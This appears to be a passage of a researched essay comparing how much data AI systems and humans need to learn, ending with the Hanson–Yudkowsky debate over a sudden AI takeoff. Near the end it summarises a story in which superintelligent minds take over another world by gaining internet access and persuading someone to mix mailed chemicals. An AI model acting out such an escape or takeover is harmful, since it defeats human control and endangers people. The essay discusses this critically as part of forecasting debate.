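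The three systems can only solve grid puzzles, and they do poorly on harder ones. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, a later version of the test whose rules interact in more complicated ways. Large pretrained models have done much better, with Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reaching 84.6% in February 2026. The third version of the test replaces the puzzles with small video games that come without instructions, so a system has to work out the goal by experimenting.

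The small networks succeed because their assumptions suit coloured grids, while a large language model succeeds by drawing on a much broader store of patterns. The LessWrong post argues that as models' representations get richer, the number of examples they need to learn a new abstract pattern approaches the number a person needs. Gemini's score fits that view, though Gemini was trained on far more data than any person receives.

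### From one game to many

AlphaZero's method is general, but each network it produces plays a single game. DeepMind next tried to train agents that could play games they had never seen. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes XLand, a program that generates three-dimensional worlds and goals for the players in them. A goal might be to put a purple ball near a yellow pyramid, or to stay out of an opponent's sight.

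The agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, and each agent in the final generation took 200 billion steps. Throughout training, the system selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at that point. The agents could then make progress on games that the researchers had designed by hand and kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When they had not learned how to solve a game, they often moved objects around until the goal was met.

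The follow-up, *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), describes AdA, an agent built on a transformer with a memory of its recent attempts. Its version of XLand could generate more than 10^40 different tasks, some with hidden rules about what happens when two objects touch. AdA learned new tasks within a few minutes, about as quickly as people did. It did this by trying things out and remembering the results, with no change to its parameters.

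This is in-context learning, acquired without any text. It also fits Raventós and colleagues' finding about the variety of training tasks. An agent that plays the same few games repeatedly can memorise what works in each, but an agent that rarely plays the same game twice does better by learning how to experiment.

AdA's speed came after very slow training, as did a language model's ability to pick up a notation from one example. AdA's generality is also limited. Every task in XLand has the same physics and the same kinds of objects and goals, so an agent can be good at nearly all of them without knowing anything about arithmetic or medicine. The people who write a task generator decide what range of subjects it covers, however many tasks it produces, and nobody has written one that covers most of what people can do.

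### Problems a model writes for itself

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model writes its own programming problems and then tries to solve them. Each problem consists of a short program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three missing. The model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs. A computer runs the code to check the answer, so no person has to mark it.

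The model earns a reward both for solving problems and for writing useful ones. For a problem that the solver gets right in a share s of its attempts,

reward for writing it = 1 − s

except that the reward is zero if no attempt succeeds. A problem that the solver always gets right earns nothing either. The best problem is therefore one that the model can solve only occasionally, which gives it something to learn.

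A model with 7 billion parameters, trained without any outside problems, improved by about ten percentage points on average across a set of mathematics and programming tests. It improved on mathematics even though it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more, about 13 points with 14 billion parameters compared with 6 points with 3 billion.

The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. The starting models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which was pretrained on up to 18 trillion tokens, more than Llama 3.1, and they could already write Python and do mathematics. A network with random parameters would produce random symbols that almost never ran as code, so it would hardly ever earn a reward. AlphaStar faced a milder form of this exploration problem. Go avoids it because even random players finish games, and one side always wins.

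Self-generated practice therefore seems to work when the environment gives useful feedback to a complete beginner, as Go does, or when the learner already knows enough to succeed sometimes. For broad skills such as programming and mathematics, the systems that have succeeded got their starting knowledge from human text.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI has come to rely too heavily on human data. They say that this data is running out in important fields, and that a system trained to imitate people can't discover what people don't yet know. They want agents that act in the world over long periods and learn from measurable results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam scores, instead of from a person's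 opinion of an answer.

One of their main examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving mathematical theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on the work of human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. But like AlphaStar, it needed the human examples to get started, so it is stronger evidence for adding experience to human data than for replacing human data.

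Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they go further and call synthetic data "a big mistake". They base this on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be an approximation that needs constant updating. Today's language models stop changing their parameters once training ends, and Sutton thinks such models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He says all learning is continual and that it is odd for the field to need a special term for it.

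An agent that keeps learning has to avoid *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old skills as it acquires new ones. Sutton considers this "totally curable" with continual backprop, a method he and Javed have worked on. They are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that learns throughout its life and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses, but they have not yet achieved this. The claim about a quarter of intelligence is hard to assess because there is no agreed scale for measuring intelligence.

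The big world hypothesis is a serious objection to training entirely in simulation. AlphaGo Zero's simulator was perfect because the rules of Go fully define the game. Dreamer 4's was imperfect but good enough for Minecraft, which is itself a computer program. A simulator of a hospital or a laboratory would leave out a great deal, and a system that practised only inside it could learn to exploit its errors. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* still recommends simulators for such places because real attempts there are expensive.

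The disagreement is mostly about how accurate a simulator has to be and how often it needs correcting against real-world observations. Sutton and Javed's dismissal of synthetic data is too sweeping, because training on cellular automata and training on documents generated from a model's own text each improved language models modestly.

IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026) describes more recent work at the company Induction Labs, in which a model chose its own experiments in a computer terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. The company's method led the model to up to five times more varied situations. A world model trained on this experience then beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal test that it hadn't trained on.

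This is relevant to the exploration problem, since a system that seeks out unfamiliar situations is less likely to have blind spots like KataGo's. But the model used no human-supervised data only "in that stage", so it's unclear how much it had learned from people beforehand. A terminal is also an unusually convenient place to learn, because it responds to every command immediately, never wears out, and is very easy to reset after a mistake.

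## What humans and animals learn from, and what they are born with

Language models start from random parameters, as AlphaGo Zero did. A newborn child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and then learns from far more than words. Some researchers therefore think that comparing a child's 100 million words with a language model's 15 trillion tokens makes children look more efficient than they are. Some argue that children get enormous amounts of data through their eyes, and others that evolution did most of the training before birth.

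### How much data the eyes supply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, gave the best-known estimate in a 2024 talk at Harvard. Each eye is connected to the brain by about a million nerve fibres. LeCun assumed that every fibre carries 10 bytes a second, and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years:

2 million fibres × 10 bytes × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

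A training set of 10 trillion tokens is about 2 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, a four-year-old has received 57 times as much data as a large language model.

Ten bytes a second is probably too high. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second. That is 10 bits per fibre, where LeCun assumed 80. The two eyes also see mostly the same things, so the second may add only a fifth to the total. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds, which gives

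1.2 × 10^7 bits a second × 2 × 10^8 seconds = 2.4 × 10^15 bits

Training sets have grown since LeCun's talk. Meta's Llama 4 Scout was trained on about 40 trillion tokens. A token of English is about four characters long, and each character carries roughly one bit of information that a good predictor couldn't guess. The training set therefore holds about 1.6 × 10^14 bits, and the child's eyes have supplied 15 times as much. They have supplied 38 times as much as Llama 3.1's training set holds, and 6 times as much as a set of 100 trillion tokens would hold.

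So the child has far less data than the model when measured in words, but more when measured in bits. Many of those bits are repetitive, since a child's bedroom looks much the same every morning, and the estimate corrects only for repetition that the retina removes. Much of the rest is unpredictable fine detail, as in the images that Finzi and colleagues measured.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel gives a much smaller estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens from all the senses between birth and adulthood. At four bits per token, 2.4 × 10^15 bits would be 600 trillion tokens, roughly a thousand times more than the top of his range. The estimates differ because there is no agreed way to convert what a child sees into tokens. At ten images a second and 250 tokens per image, 12 years of sight come to 500 billion tokens, which is within Patel's range. Depending on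 the conversion, a child has received either more data than a leading model or much less.

### Growing up without sight

Byrnes estimates that sight supplies more than 99% of the data that the senses send to the brain, though he notes that the figure is controversial. Yet people born blind do not fall far behind sighted people in general intelligence, which suggests that it doesn't depend on that volume of data.

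Blind children also don't seem to make up for their lack of sight by hearing more language. Campbell, Righter and colleagues, in *Comparing language input in homes of young blind and sighted children*, recorded whole days in the homes of 15 blind children and 15 similar sighted children, aged about six months to two and a half years. The two groups heard similar amounts of speech, with comparable vocabulary variety and sentence length. Parents of blind children talked slightly more about past, future and imagined events. The samples were too small to detect modest differences, but blind children clearly don't need to hear several times as many words. By adulthood, blind people are fluent, and in some studies they process words faster than sighted people.

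Blindness does slow some early learning. At around two years old, blind children's vocabularies are on average about half a year behind those of sighted children. Their grammar is less delayed. According to *Autistic-Like Features in Visually Impaired Children*, they form complex sentences about as well as sighted children, but start to use pronouns productively only at around four, and often swap "I" and "you". *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports delays in sharing attention with another person and in working out what someone else can see.

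Blind people evidently learn from language some of what sighted people learn by looking. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) found that blind toddlers say fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see", than sighted toddlers with vocabularies of the same size. The paper also reviews studies of adults, in which this difference largely disappears. Blind and sighted adults give almost identical judgements of how similar "sparkle" and "glimpse" are. Blind adults also associate blue with cold and red with hot, and the contexts in which people use colour words predict these associations. A language model has to learn about colour in much the same way, from how people use the words.

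*Does Blindness Boost Working Memory?* compared blind, partially sighted and sighted pupils in South Africa and Austria, on a scale like that of an IQ test. Blind pupils averaged higher than sighted pupils in working memory (119 against 105) but lower in verbal comprehension (83 against 95). Differences in schooling or access to books could explain part of the gap in verbal comprehension. Even if lack of sight explained all of it, 12 points would be a small loss for someone who had missed most of the sensory data a sighted pupil gets.

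### The weaker evidence from deafblind people

Byrnes says that deafblind people, too, are basically as smart and competent as people who can see and hear. The best-known cases don't establish this, because those people had some ordinary sensory experience first. Helen Keller, who learned language through touch and graduated from college, could see and hear until she was 19 months old. People born deafblind usually have other disabilities, according to *Bodily-sensory modalities are linguistic modalities*, so it is hard to tell what effect lacking sight and hearing would have on its own.

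In *Cognitive potential of children and adolescents with CHARGE syndrome and deafblindness*, Skei, Skei and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption of equal potential, which they say was "empirically unsubstantiated" until then. They studied 15 young people with CHARGE, a rare genetic condition that often damages both sight and hearing. Each took an intelligence test under standard conditions, then continued it with larger print, signed or tactile explanations and extra time. Their average score rose from 78.5 to 87.5, where 100 is normal for their age. Those with deafblindness scored well below the others at first but ended at about the same level.

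This is encouraging, but the comparison group had the same genetic condition, and each group had only seven or eight members. Deafblind people also rarely lack both senses completely. The evidence from blind people is much stronger, because many of them have no other disability.

Neither group resembles a model that learns only from text. A blind child still handles cups, falls over, hears a door close and feels the draught. People therefore don't need a quadrillion bits of visual data to become intelligent, but this doesn't show that words alone would be enough.

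### What a genome can hold

The claim about evolution is easier to check with arithmetic. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it takes two bits to record:

3 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes

Patel gives the size of the genome as 3 gigabytes, apparently by allowing a whole byte per letter, but this doesn't affect his argument. The parameters of the largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 1,000 times as much as the genome can hold. We can't have inherited anything like a trained network of that size.

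Specifying the brain's wiring would take even more space. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, Zador (2019) assumed 10^11 neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron out of 10^11 takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would take about 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome. A genome could list every connection in a tiny worm with 302 neurons, but not in a mammal.

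Zador concludes that rules in the genome for wiring the brain account for most animal behaviour. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, so neither has time to learn much. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Training an artificial network therefore has to provide what animals get from both evolution and childhood, and Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". He notes that humans are an exception, because we spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

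In Patel's view, evolution found good settings and goals for the learning process, while a person's experience is equivalent to training the parameters. This seems likely, but the genome's small size doesn't show that what we inherit replaces little data. In the earlier mushroom example, each bit of the rule that a learner already knew saved about 14 examples. At that rate, even 1% of the genome, or 7.5 megabytes, could save more than 800 million examples. Brains don't learn by choosing from a list of logical rules, so this figure is only an illustration, but a prior of 7.5 megabytes could replace a lot of data even though a network of that size would be very small.

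### Compressing a network into a smaller one

Zador's group later tested whether a skill can survive this kind of compression. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 parameters, represented the genome. It took the labels of any two neurons in the large network and produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network for a while, fitted the small one to its connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one, and repeated this many times.

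A large network built from the final "genome" recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained one. With more than 1,000-fold compression, it still recognised 79%. In a harder test with colour photographs, a network built with 92-fold compression started at 76% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing and 89% for full training.

The compressed networks began with a higher score but then improved at the ordinary rate. A network that started from digits learned about clothing slightly more slowly. In one sign of something more general, the first two layers of the photograph network were more helpful to a new network learning to read house numbers when they had passed through the bottleneck than when they were copied directly.

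The experiment is good evidence that a small genome can encode a specific skill, such as recognising a predator. It is weaker evidence about why people learn quickly, because the researchers selected for skill at birth, not speed of learning. The compression was also at most about 1,000-fold, whereas Zador's figures imply 600,000-fold compression for the brain.

### Hiding what players already know

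Another approach is to stop people from using their prior knowledge and measure how much they slow down. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, began with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Without instructions, 40 people finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 inputs. Another 40 took two minutes to finish a version of the same game whose pictures gave no hint of what anything was. A reinforcement learning program needed about 4 million inputs for either version.

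The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player collects a key and opens a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. A separate group of 120 people played each version.

| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
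| Pictures mislead, so that coins and ice cream kill | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space misleads, and no two platforms or ladders match | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual cues are missing | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. The average might have been higher still if everyone had continued.

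The most basic knowledge helped people most. Knowing that a key opens a door helped less than knowing that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Infants seem to acquire these ideas roughly in order of importance. They have some notion of an object by two months and group similar things by three to five months, but recognise individual kinds of object quickly only at 18 to 24 months.

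People took about 11 times longer without the visual cues, but they still needed far less play than the program. Their 20 minutes comes to about 60,000 inputs at the pace of the small game. The program needed over 60 times as many to finish an easier game, even though its designers had given it a reward for curiosity. The comparison is rough, because a stronger program might do much better and the human players could still use a lot of what they already knew, such as that things fall and that the left arrow key moves a character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they could barely finish the game themselves, even after hundreds of attempts at an earlier version.

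Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, the researchers put extra rewards in empty parts of the screen. People went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and a program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with built-in ideas about objects

If prior knowledge helps people learn quickly, a program with similar knowledge should learn quickly too. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes such a program, called EMPA. It is built with the assumptions that a game contains objects of several kinds, that some of them have goals, and that something happens when two of them touch, such as one pushing or destroying the other. It has to learn the particular rules of each game.

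EMPA does this by comparing possible descriptions of the game, much as Solomonoff's ideal learner compares programs. With ten kinds of object, its language can describe about 3.6 × 10^37 different games. Identifying one of them takes about 125 bits of information, so a few hundred well-chosen observations could be enough. EMPA then uses the most probable description to simulate the game and plan its next moves.

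The researchers tested EMPA, 300 people and DDQN, a standard deep learning program, on 90 simple games. They measured efficiency by how many levels each player completed and how few steps it took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and it beat people on about two thirds. DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In a game about pushing boxes into holes, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, while DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two.

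This is the clearest evidence that the right prior can replace a great deal of experience. However, the designers made the test easier in two ways. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to learn to see. The games were also written in the language EMPA uses for its hypotheses, which guaranteed that the true rules were among the hypotheses it could consider. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (2025) adds that EMPA is far too slow for complex domains because it has to run its simulator so often while planning. People have a prior that works for kitchens and friendships as well as for box puzzles, and nobody knows how to specify that prior formally.

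### A chick and a network in the same box

Games don't show how a newborn learns to see objects. Chicks are useful for studying this because they can walk on their first day and need no parents, so researchers can control everything they see. In an experiment by Justin Wood, chicks hatched in darkness and spent a week in a chamber where a screen showed one object turning through only 60 degrees. In the second week, a screen at one end showed the same object from a new angle and a screen at the other showed a different object. The chicks spent more time with the familiar object at all 11 new angles tested.

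In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) built a copy of the chicks' chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual chick around in it and recorded 80,000 images from its point of view. They then trained vision transformers on those images alone. These networks have little built-in knowledge of space, but they were trained on the assumption that images less than a third of a second apart show much the same thing. They did as well as the chicks or better. Convolutional networks, whose design suits images, did better still.

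The chicks and the networks received more similar amounts of data than one might expect. The networks' 80,000 images cover just over two hours at ten images a second. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick that sleeps half the time takes in about 430,000 images on its first day and about 3 million over the week. The networks went through their images 100 times, so they processed 8 million in total.

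The networks also had help that the chicks didn't. To get an answer out of each network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on 11,000 labelled images of both objects. This gave the networks an advantage in the main comparison, though a version without labels still did better than chance. The result still suggests that animals don't have a special advantage at every kind of learning. An ordinary transformer can learn to recognise an object from a newborn's experience of it, if the images come in the order an animal would see them.

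### Learning words from one child's camera

Researchers have also trained neural networks on part of a real child's experience. A boy called Sam sometimes wore a head-mounted camera between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Scientific American's *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words* describes how Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues at New York University used 61 hours of the footage, about 1% of the time Sam was awake in those months. They paired still frames with transcripts of what people were saying, then trained an image network and a text network to give each frame and its matching words similar internal codes.

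The researchers then tested whether the model could match the name of an object, such as a ball, to one of four images. It was right 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did almost as well as two models trained on far more language, and it recognised many objects in new pictures. Jessica Sullivan, a psychologist who helped record the footage, had thought that nobody could learn a word's meaning without special inborn machinery, but she changed her mind.

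The model learned only tens of words, all nouns for things in view. It was good at "sand" and "car" but at chance or below on "hand" and "room", and the words it did well on were not the same ones children find easy. It also received written transcripts, while a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. So the study shows that a general method can start to connect words with things, which is a small part of what Sam had learned by his second birthday.

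For *The BabyView Dataset* (2024), Bria Long and colleagues collected 493 hours of head-camera video from young children. Models improved as they trained on more of it, but they still did worse than models trained on curated datasets, especially at vision. The Princeton models trained only on recorded speech are also a limited advance. No network trained on what a child sees and hears has yet come close to a three-year-old's abilities.

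### Watching and doing

Another limitation of head-camera footage is that a network can learn from where the child looked but can't direct the camera elsewhere. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics describes the work of Caroline Rowland, who thinks this limitation matters a great deal. Children create their own opportunities to learn by crawling towards new toys, putting them in their mouths and pointing at things they want to hear about.

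In a classic experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens must move themselves to learn to guide their behavior by sight (*Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior*, 1963). They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, which each pair spent inside a striped drum. One kitten could walk around, and its movements turned a bar that carried the other in a small basket, so both saw nearly the same thing. The walking kittens soon stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, blinked at approaching objects and avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did none of this, but they caught up after two days of moving freely in the light.

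One kitten therefore learned far more than the other from the same images. But the skills it learned all involve matching movement to sight, which an animal can hardly learn without moving. Boredom may also partly explain the difference. Richard Walk and colleagues reported in 1988 that kittens that couldn't walk around but had toy cars to watch also learned to avoid the drop. And the chick networks learned to recognise objects from recordings of someone else's movements. Acting on the world clearly helps with some skills, and for others it may mostly be a way to get more useful data.

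### Children who miss out on language

Children raised in extreme isolation lack much of the data other people learn from, but a single case can't separate the effects of missing language from those of everything else that was missing. A girl known as Genie spent most of her childhood shut alone in a room in Los Angeles, until the authorities found her in 1970, when she was 13. She later learned many words but never mastered ordinary English grammar, which fits the idea that people have to learn a first language early. But her father had also beaten and starved her, and doctors couldn't tell whether she had been disabled from birth.

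Deaf children provide better evidence. According to *Somatosensory processing in deaf and deafblind individuals*, only about 5% of them have deaf parents who sign. Many of the others go without a full language for months or years, often in loving homes. Long deprivation harms their linguistic, emotional and cognitive development, and very late learners don't seem to develop the usual left-brain dominance for language. But deaf children from signing families also have fewer other medical conditions, so language deprivation may not explain all of the difference between the groups.

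Shorter delays have a milder effect, and they help test why word learning speeds up with age, as Frank found. It is still unclear whether a maturing brain is the main cause. If it is, a child who starts late should learn much faster than a baby. Campbell, Davis and colleagues matched deaf children who started learning American Sign Language late with others who had learned it from birth and had equally large vocabularies. The late starters were 13 months older on average, but had been learning for 22 months, compared with 26 for the others. Deaf children with cochlear implants had been hearing speech for 21 months, compared with 24 for hearing children with equally large vocabularies.

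Older beginners were only slightly faster, which suggests that accumulated knowledge of language matters more than age. The researchers didn't design the study to test this. The late signers were learning from parents who weren't fluent, and implants transmit speech imperfectly, either of which could hide an advantage of being older.

Nicaraguan Sign Language shows how much children can add to poor input. Until the late 1970s, most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with each other and used improvised gestures at home. New schools in Managua brought hundreds of them together, and they began to develop a shared way of signing. Younger children who arrived later made it more systematic. In *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (2004), Ann Senghas, Sotaro Kita and Asli Özyürek asked people to describe a cartoon cat rolling down a hill. Hearing Nicaraguans usually showed the rolling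 and the descent in a single gesture, and the oldest signers often did the same. Younger signers tended to use one sign for "roll" and another for "down", which they could combine with other signs.

The younger children had no fluent adults to copy this pattern from, so they must have already had some preference for reusable parts, though it needn't be specific to language. The signing around them lacked structure, but they had years of daily conversation with each other. Children without such a community, who grow up as the only deaf person in a hearing family, invent gestures with some order but not a full language.

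### How much practice an adult needs

Evolution and childhood experience explain much of the difference between a person and an untrained network. They explain less of the difference between an educated adult and a pretrained model, because both have already learned a great deal. Patel says that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while networks trained on millions of hours of demonstrations still can't do complex, open-ended work with one. He also says that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenage driver, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's life.

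That range fits one of the two companies he names. Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its software, which would take about 330 million hours at 30 miles an hour. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 80,000 hours, so the ratio is around 4,000. Waymo's 200 million miles give a ratio of only about 80, though this leaves out its billions of simulated miles. The companies may not train on every mile, and both want a car that drives more safely than a beginner. The gap is still large, but it is much less certain than the difference in word counts.

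Adults may also need little practice because they choose it well. A learner driver who keeps stalling will practise using the clutch rather than repeat the whole journey. EMPA similarly looked for pairs of objects it hadn't yet seen touch, and made long plans to bring them together. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this with random exploration, EMPA failed badly at games that required a long series of correct moves, even though it kept all its built-in knowledge of objects. Language models learn most of their skills from text someone else has selected and from repeated attempts at tasks someone else has set. Choosing practice better might therefore save a lot of data, but EMPA could choose well only because it had a short list of things that might happen.

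## What data needs imply for a sudden emergence of intelligence

Some researchers expect AI to jump from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days to months, perhaps in a single isolated project. The usual name for this is a *sudden takeoff*, or "foom" in the slang of the people who argue about it. The philosopher David Thorstad lists several prominent thinkers who have defended a closely related idea, the singularity hypothesis. One is Ray Solomonoff, who devised the ideal learner that needs so little data. A common objection to a sudden takeoff has three steps:

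1. General intelligence requires a great deal of data or experience.
2. Gathering it takes time, money and contact with the world.
3. An isolated system therefore can't leap to superhuman ability.

Step 1 holds for every method that has produced broadly capable AI so far, but people learn from far less text. The objection fails if someone finds a method that learns as efficiently as a person, or if a project can get enough experience without waiting for events in the real world.

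### Knowledge as the bottleneck

The economist Robin Hanson based his case on accumulated knowledge. From June to December 2008, he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky, Hanson and colleagues (2013) collected the exchange in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull far ahead of everything else within "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

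Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the size of the undiscovered insights about how thinking works. A powerful enough insight would let one team build an AI better at finding further insights, and that AI might soon know more than the rest of the world. Hanson thought such insights were very rare. Research on innovation finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be an exception. In AI Impacts' summary of his views, intelligence consists of many tools, each useful for a limited range of problems. He expected superintelligent machines to get their abilities "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources".

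In the debate, Yudkowsky argued that humans overtook animals, despite the animals' head start of millions of years, because human brains work better. Hanson said the rest of us would still outcompete people with improved brains who lived alone in a forest, because we have everything society has built up. Both have a point. A chimpanzee in a library won't learn physics, and a clever person with no books or teachers won't learn much of it either. But an AI project doesn't have to start without society's knowledge, because its developers can supply the books.

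François Chollet, who proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, made a different argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. In his view, a mind is one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture, so improving the brain alone achieves little. He doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would even learn to use the body's eight limbs. "A smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape", he wrote, and he cited children who grew up in the wild and never learned to speak.

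Those children are weak evidence because, like Genie, they were deprived of far more than language. Nicaragua's deaf children added their own structure to the signing around them, though they had each other to communicate with.

Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that any learner needs some experience, but objected that Chollet had given no reason to think it needs a lot. Perhaps an AI would take three days to learn to use an octopus's body. His example of a general learner is Laplace's rule for predicting a coin of unknown bias:

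chance of heads next = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule's estimate reaches roughly three quarters within a dozen flips and is close to 73% after a couple of hundred. The rule can do the same for a coin with any other bias, so its generality adds little to the data it needs.

The coin example has only one unknown number, though, far fewer than the world has. In the earlier mushroom case, the number of examples needed rose with the number of bits needed to specify the rule. So the coin example doesn't show that a little experience is enough to learn about the world, although Yudkowsky is right that Chollet's argument doesn't show that a lot is required.

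### What three frames of video could reveal

In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky had already argued that an ideal reasoner would need very little data. The story is set in a world where the average person is much cleverer than in ours. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit a second for a month and a half, and the 4,194,304 bits turn out to form a picture. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the fifth, physicists have worked out enough of the laws of the senders' universe to predict the picture almost exactly.

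The first three pictures together take up about 1.6 megabytes. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He says each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Millions of bits could therefore single out one theory from an enormous number.

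*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple* (2023), by a computational physicist, calls the passage wrong or at least misleading. Some arithmetic supports the criticism. At 30 frames a second, an apple falls about two centimetres by the third frame. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by roughly one part in a billion. Over two centimetres, that is less than the width of an atom, which no webcam could detect. The frames might lead a reasoner to think of the theory, but they couldn't show that it was better than Newton's.

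Yudkowsky claims only that the reasoner would have the theory in mind, so the arithmetic doesn't refute him. But it does show that the reasoner would need a better measurement to choose between the theories, such as how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. The reasoner also couldn't work out arbitrary facts from the apple, such as which drugs interact badly in people with a rare disease.

The characters also make up for their lack of data with an enormous amount of thought. Their whole civilisation spends ten years on each picture, and an ideal reasoner would need unlimited computing power. So the story supports the idea that computation can replace much observation, but it gives no reason to think that a small amount of computation would be enough.

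The characters eventually take over the senders' world in three of the senders' days, which is half a billion years for the characters. They do this by getting internet access, reading the senders' physics papers and persuading someone to mix chemicals that arrive by post. Even here, the decisive steps depend on the senders' experiments and on contact with the senders' world.

### Two readings of AlphaGo Zero

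In October 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength at Go after three days of playing itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence against Hanson. The program surpassed centuries of accumulated human Go knowledge without using any of it, and its design was simpler than those of its predecessors. Yudkowsky also pointed out that in two years Go programs had gone from never seriously challenging a professional to being far stronger than any human, without any program needing to improve its own design.

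Yudkowsky anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system, while the real world contains many facts that a learner can only get by observation. Hanson's position would then depend on these facts being very hard to learn, even for an AI that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days. Yudkowsky thought this was dangerous to rely on and asked people to watch for evidence against it.

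Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more of the simple, general tools that computer science had produced for decades, such as programs that sort lists or fit statistical models far better than people do. He accepted that an economy run by AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outdo the rest of the world across tasks as varied as those in the whole economy. He said that most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and that finding another tool is little evidence about whether that will change.

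Hanson's reading of AlphaGo Zero has held up better. DeepMind's AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi without human games, but the company's later program AlphaStar relied on human games to learn StarCraft II. The systems that became broadly capable were language models, which start by learning from human writing. But Hanson's estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks badly wrong.

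Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3. These models had a simple, standard design, and with enough computation they beat many specialised programs. This supports Yudkowsky's emphasis on simplicity, but the same models also support Hanson's view of content, because almost everything they learned came from people.

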